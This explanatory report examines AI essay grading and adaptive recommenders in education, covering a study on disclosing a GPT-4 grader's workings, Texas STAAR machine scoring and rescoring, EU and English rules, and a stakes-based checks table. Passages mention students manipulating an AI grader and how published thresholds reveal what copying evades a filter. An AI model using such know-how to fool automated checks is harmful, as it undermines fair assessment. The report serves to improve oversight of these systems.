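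Orgill and colleagues tested the effect of telling students how an AI grader works. They recruited 155 students from an introductory computing course to explain pieces of code in plain English, with a GPT-4 grader commenting on their answers. Before starting, 81 randomly chosen students read that the grader judged overall meaning, not keywords, that it was about as accurate as human graders, and that they could reword an answer if they thought the grader was wrong. They took a short quiz to check their understanding, and each coding question then showed them the grader's accuracy on earlier students' answers. The other 74 students learned only that an AI was grading them.

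On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average and the others rated it at 0.59. The informed students were no more willing to have it grade their exams (0.78 against 0.84), and the two groups did about equally well on a test afterwards. Of the nine survey questions on which the groups were compared, only the one about accuracy showed a clear difference. If the questions were unrelated and informing students had no effect, there would be about a one in five chance of a difference that clear on at least one question.

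The activity was short and earned only a little extra credit, so students had little reason to game it, and the study can't show whether the information would have helped them cheat. The study also disclosed the grader's general approach and accuracy but not its instructions, which a student could exploit most directly.

Chiang and colleagues recommend always giving students the grader's full instructions. Over half of their engineering and computer science students, and 47% of those in the liberal arts, found it unacceptable to be marked by a grader whose instructions they couldn't see. Some may also want the instructions to help them manipulate the grader, which nearly half of the class had tried to do. The teaching team itself withheld a second set of instructions, used to detect manipulation, because it feared that publishing them would help students fool both the grader and the check.

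It seems sensible for a school to publish the criteria, some marked examples, the grader's accuracy, the existence of checks and the way to appeal, but to withhold the detector's exact settings and any unused audit questions. Texas has published some of its settings. According to its technical report, the program gives zero to an essay if 80% of the text exactly matches the test's own wording, so anyone who reads the report knows how much copying will get past the filter. Coaching companies do read such reports. The settings also need to change from time to time, since Pearson's candidates kept finding new templates after each update.

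### Fixes for a recommender

Reserving some recommendations for variety is easy to program, but deciding how many to reserve is hard. In the example of statistics and geometry, the platform had to split more than half of its recommendations evenly between the two subjects before a small early lead stopped growing, though a weaker feedback loop would require a smaller share. Each reserved recommendation may go to something the learner doesn't need, and the evidence that the method works comes mostly from simulations. The method also fails if learners can skip the reserved recommendations.

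A coverage rule sets a minimum amount of work for each topic or level of difficulty. The quota in the Taipei trial covered about 40% of the problems in each module and still left the adaptive tutor room to help. Required problems take time, and a pupil who is struggling with fractions may need all 15 problems on fractions, so a teacher should be able to waive the rule. Pupils can also rush through the required problems to get back to the ones they like, so the rule should count only the problems they solve.

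Both rules limit what a recommender does without changing its aim. Developers can instead reward it for what learners can do later, such as their score on an unaided test a month after the exercises. Clicks, completed tasks and right answers on the next question all arrive quickly, which is why most systems use them. Later learning arrives slowly and is hard to credit to any one exercise. A rough rule gives the number of pupils needed to detect an effect:

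pupils needed in each group ≈ 16 / (difference in SD)²

It takes about 40,000 pupils per exercise to reliably detect that one exercise raises later test scores by 0.02 SD more than another. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, which a whole unit of lessons might produce, takes about 1,600 pupils per unit. A reward based on later tests therefore suits large platforms that compare whole sequences of work. It also steers learners towards whatever those tests contain, so it matters that the tests cover the whole syllabus.

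Teachers can also override the recommendations. A teacher may know that a pupil is bored, or that the tutor's assessment of her is wrong because of how she writes, and a brief retest can settle the question. But overriding recommendations takes attention, and a teacher with 30 pupils on 30 different paths may stop checking them. At Edgenuity, teachers could change the marks, but students saw little sign that they did. A school that finds few overrides in its logs can't tell whether teachers are satisfied or aren't checking. To find out, it could ask them to judge 20 recommendations each term, including some deliberately unsuitable ones.

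### Texas: machine scoring with human review

Texas redesigned its state tests in 2023 to include essays in every grade and far more written answers. In September, the Texas Education Agency announced that a program would mark the essays first and people would read about a quarter of them. The new system began with that December's tests. The agency estimated that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many readers and cost $15 million to $20 million more a year. According to a May 2026 article in the Austin Chronicle, the state hired almost 10,000 fewer readers in 2024 than in 2023 and saved about $9.8 million.

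The first round of machine-marked tests produced a surge of zeros on the essays. State officials gave other reasons for the low scores, including the large number of students retaking the exam. Districts doubted this and began asking for people to rescore the answers. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. In 2026 the reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. A machine had given 58% of the original marks and people the other 42%.

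Districts have good reason to ask for rescoring. The state grades each school from A to F, largely on these tests, and five failing grades in a row can lead to a state takeover. The Austin Chronicle reports that rescoring raised the results of 38 campuses in Arlington, a city near Dallas, and moved some from an F to a D. Pupils can also benefit. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) describes a Dallas high school that sent in 59 tests. Scores rose on 22 of them, and seven went from failing to passing. One of those students could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team.

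A request for a second reading costs $50 if the score doesn't improve, according to *Reporting Events*, the Texas Education Agency's guide for districts. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025 and scores rose on 35% of them, so it would have paid about $176,000 in fees, or $93 for each higher score. The principal of the Dallas high school said that parents there were unlikely to risk $50 themselves. Whether a pupil gets a second reading therefore depends on the district's budget and on how much its officials know about the process.

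The rescoring results are not an error rate, because districts choose which tests to send and naturally choose the ones that look too low. Reviews also can't lower a score, according to the Longview News-Journal. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, and any marker, human or machine, gives it a 2 a quarter of the time, a 3 half the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. If an equally good second marker rescored many such essays, 31% would get a higher mark and 31% a lower one. If lower marks were ignored, 31% would rise and none would fall. If districts sent in only the essays that got a 2, 75% would rise.

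So two equally good ways of marking could produce the 28% of requests that had raised a score by late July 2025, or the 21% in 2026. The fall from 28% to 21% would also be expected if districts had sent their most promising cases first and a wider range later.

The 58% is also hard to interpret. The program marked about 72% of answers on its own in 2024. If its share was similar in 2026, and machine and human marks were equally likely to be raised, about 72% of the raised scores that year would have been machine-marked. The lower figure may not mean that the machine marked more accurately, because the program sends people the answers that are hardest to mark, and districts may have been more likely to challenge some kinds of answer than others.

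The third-grade results are harder to explain. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Careful selection of tests could explain the high share of increases, but two competent markers shouldn't often differ by four points out of ten. The program gives some essays zero without anyone reading them, so checking a sample of those zeros would be a good way to look for the cause.

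The state defends the system on several grounds. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article, adds that rescoring changed less than 0.5% of all the open-ended answers on the reading tests. That figure isn't an error rate either, since nobody rescored most of the other answers. The random sample is better evidence. In spring 2024 the program gave the same score as the reader on about 78% of the two-point short answers, slightly more often than two readers agreed with each other, and its agreement was similar for Black, Latino and white students. But the program had been trained on some of the same answers, so these results make it look somewhat better than it is.

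A group of districts sued Texas over its testing and school ratings, and lost in July 2025. According to the opinion, Andrew Ho, who advises Texas on its tests and testified for the state, found "a real decline in achievement" and no fault in the scoring. The judge also pointed out that when a machine and a person disagree about an essay, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. An audit test would be a better way to check Ho's finding.

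Rescoring essays to check agreement with readers also can't show whether students now write for the machine. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told the Austin Chronicle that she thinks she once used AI to give feedback on a practice essay, since AI was "who's going to be your evaluator". This is only one teacher's account, but it describes the kind of washback a state would want to study.

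A separate review in 2026 helped more students than all the districts' requests did. According to the Texas Tribune, experts checked the short typed answers on more than 1.6 million exams and gave about 27,200 students extra credit, for example by accepting "ferst" for "first". The essay-marking program had not graded any of those answers, so the errors came from the original answer rules. Because the state checked everyone's answers, no district had to suspect a mistake or pay a fee.

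Texas has since moved part of the essay review in the same direction. The Texas Education Agency (2026) announced that, starting with the December 2025 tests, it would automatically rescore essays when a student's total was within one point of the next performance level. This focuses readers' time on the essays where a single point matters most. But it checks only students just below a cutoff, and if the automatic review can't lower a score, just as the requested one can't, it will also produce some undeserved passes.

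Suppose the pass mark is 3 and marks follow the earlier pattern, a point too low a quarter of the time and a point too high a quarter of the time. With one marker, a quarter of the students who deserve a 3 fail, and a quarter of those who deserve a 2 pass. If everyone who gets a 2 has a second reading that can only raise the mark, undeserved failures fall from 25% to 6%, but undeserved passes rise from 25% to 38%. Rereading the essays just above the line as well, and letting marks move both ways, would avoid that increase. Whether to do so depends on which mistake is worse, and holding back a student who can write may well do more harm than promoting one who nearly can.

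Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that a new programme called the Student Success Tool will replace STAAR from the 2027–28 school year. Pupils in grades 3 to 8 will take three shorter tests a year. The first two will be adaptive, with questions that depend on earlier answers, and will have no written responses. The final reading test will have one essay, whereas the spring 2024 test had one essay and two short written answers in each grade. The law keeps free automatic rescoring for scores near the performance levels, and districts can still request more rescoring. Students who graduate after August 2027 will no longer need to pass the English II exam.

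Texas is changing the system, the stakes and the review together, so it will be hard to tell which change had which effect. Fewer written answers mean less marking and fewer disputes, but they may also give teachers less reason to have pupils write short explanations of what they have read. A district that cares about this should record, before the old test ends, how often its classes write such explanations.

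### Legal rules on marking and steering

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding who gets a place, evaluating learning outcomes, judging what level of education suits someone, and watching for cheating during tests. Evaluating learning outcomes includes using the results to steer what a student learns next, so the rules cover adaptive tutors as well as essay graders. Suppliers must manage risks, document how their systems work, keep logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Schools must assign competent people to that oversight and tell students when a system helps make decisions about them.

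An exception covers systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile individuals, which a tutor that estimates each learner's ability probably does. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the member states and the European Parliament both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. Schools and suppliers can plan for that date but should confirm it in the current text of the law.

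England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said in 2024 that an exam board may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, because its rules require human judgement. Exam boards may use AI in other ways, such as checking the quality of human marking. The Texas system would not meet that standard, because no person reads about 72% of the answers. Ofqual's rules apply to regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A-levels, not to a teacher who uses a chatbot to comment on homework.

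Requiring a person to take part in grading is easier than making them read carefully. Someone who sees the machine's mark first may just agree with it. Texas avoids this by hiding the program's score from its human readers, and a school can avoid it by having the teacher mark first and compare afterwards.

### Matching checks to stakes

The table runs from uses where a mistake does little harm to decisions that are hard to reverse. The checks in each row add to those in the rows above, where those apply.

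| What depends on the system | Before using it | While it runs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and comments on drafts | Edit about 20 answers to see what raises the mark | Read a few drafts each month | The student |
| The next exercise | Compare the syllabus with the exercise list | Log everything offered, set minimum coverage and retest regularly | The software, with teacher override |
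| Part of a course grade | Compare with human marks on local work, try misleading answers and repair the rubric | Average several runs, supervise one piece of work and allow appeals | The teacher |
| Course or track choices | Check whether suggestions favour easy courses or differ by group | Compare choices with those of earlier years | The student, with an adviser |
| Passing, graduating or admission | Have outsiders test the scorer, including by student group | Have people read a random sample and every answer near a cut-off, on both sides, and run an audit test each year | A trained person who hasn't seen the machine's mark |
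| School ratings and funding | Publish the margin of error for each school | Rescore by a fixed rule, free of charge, so that reviews don't depend on who can pay | Officials, using other evidence as well as scores |
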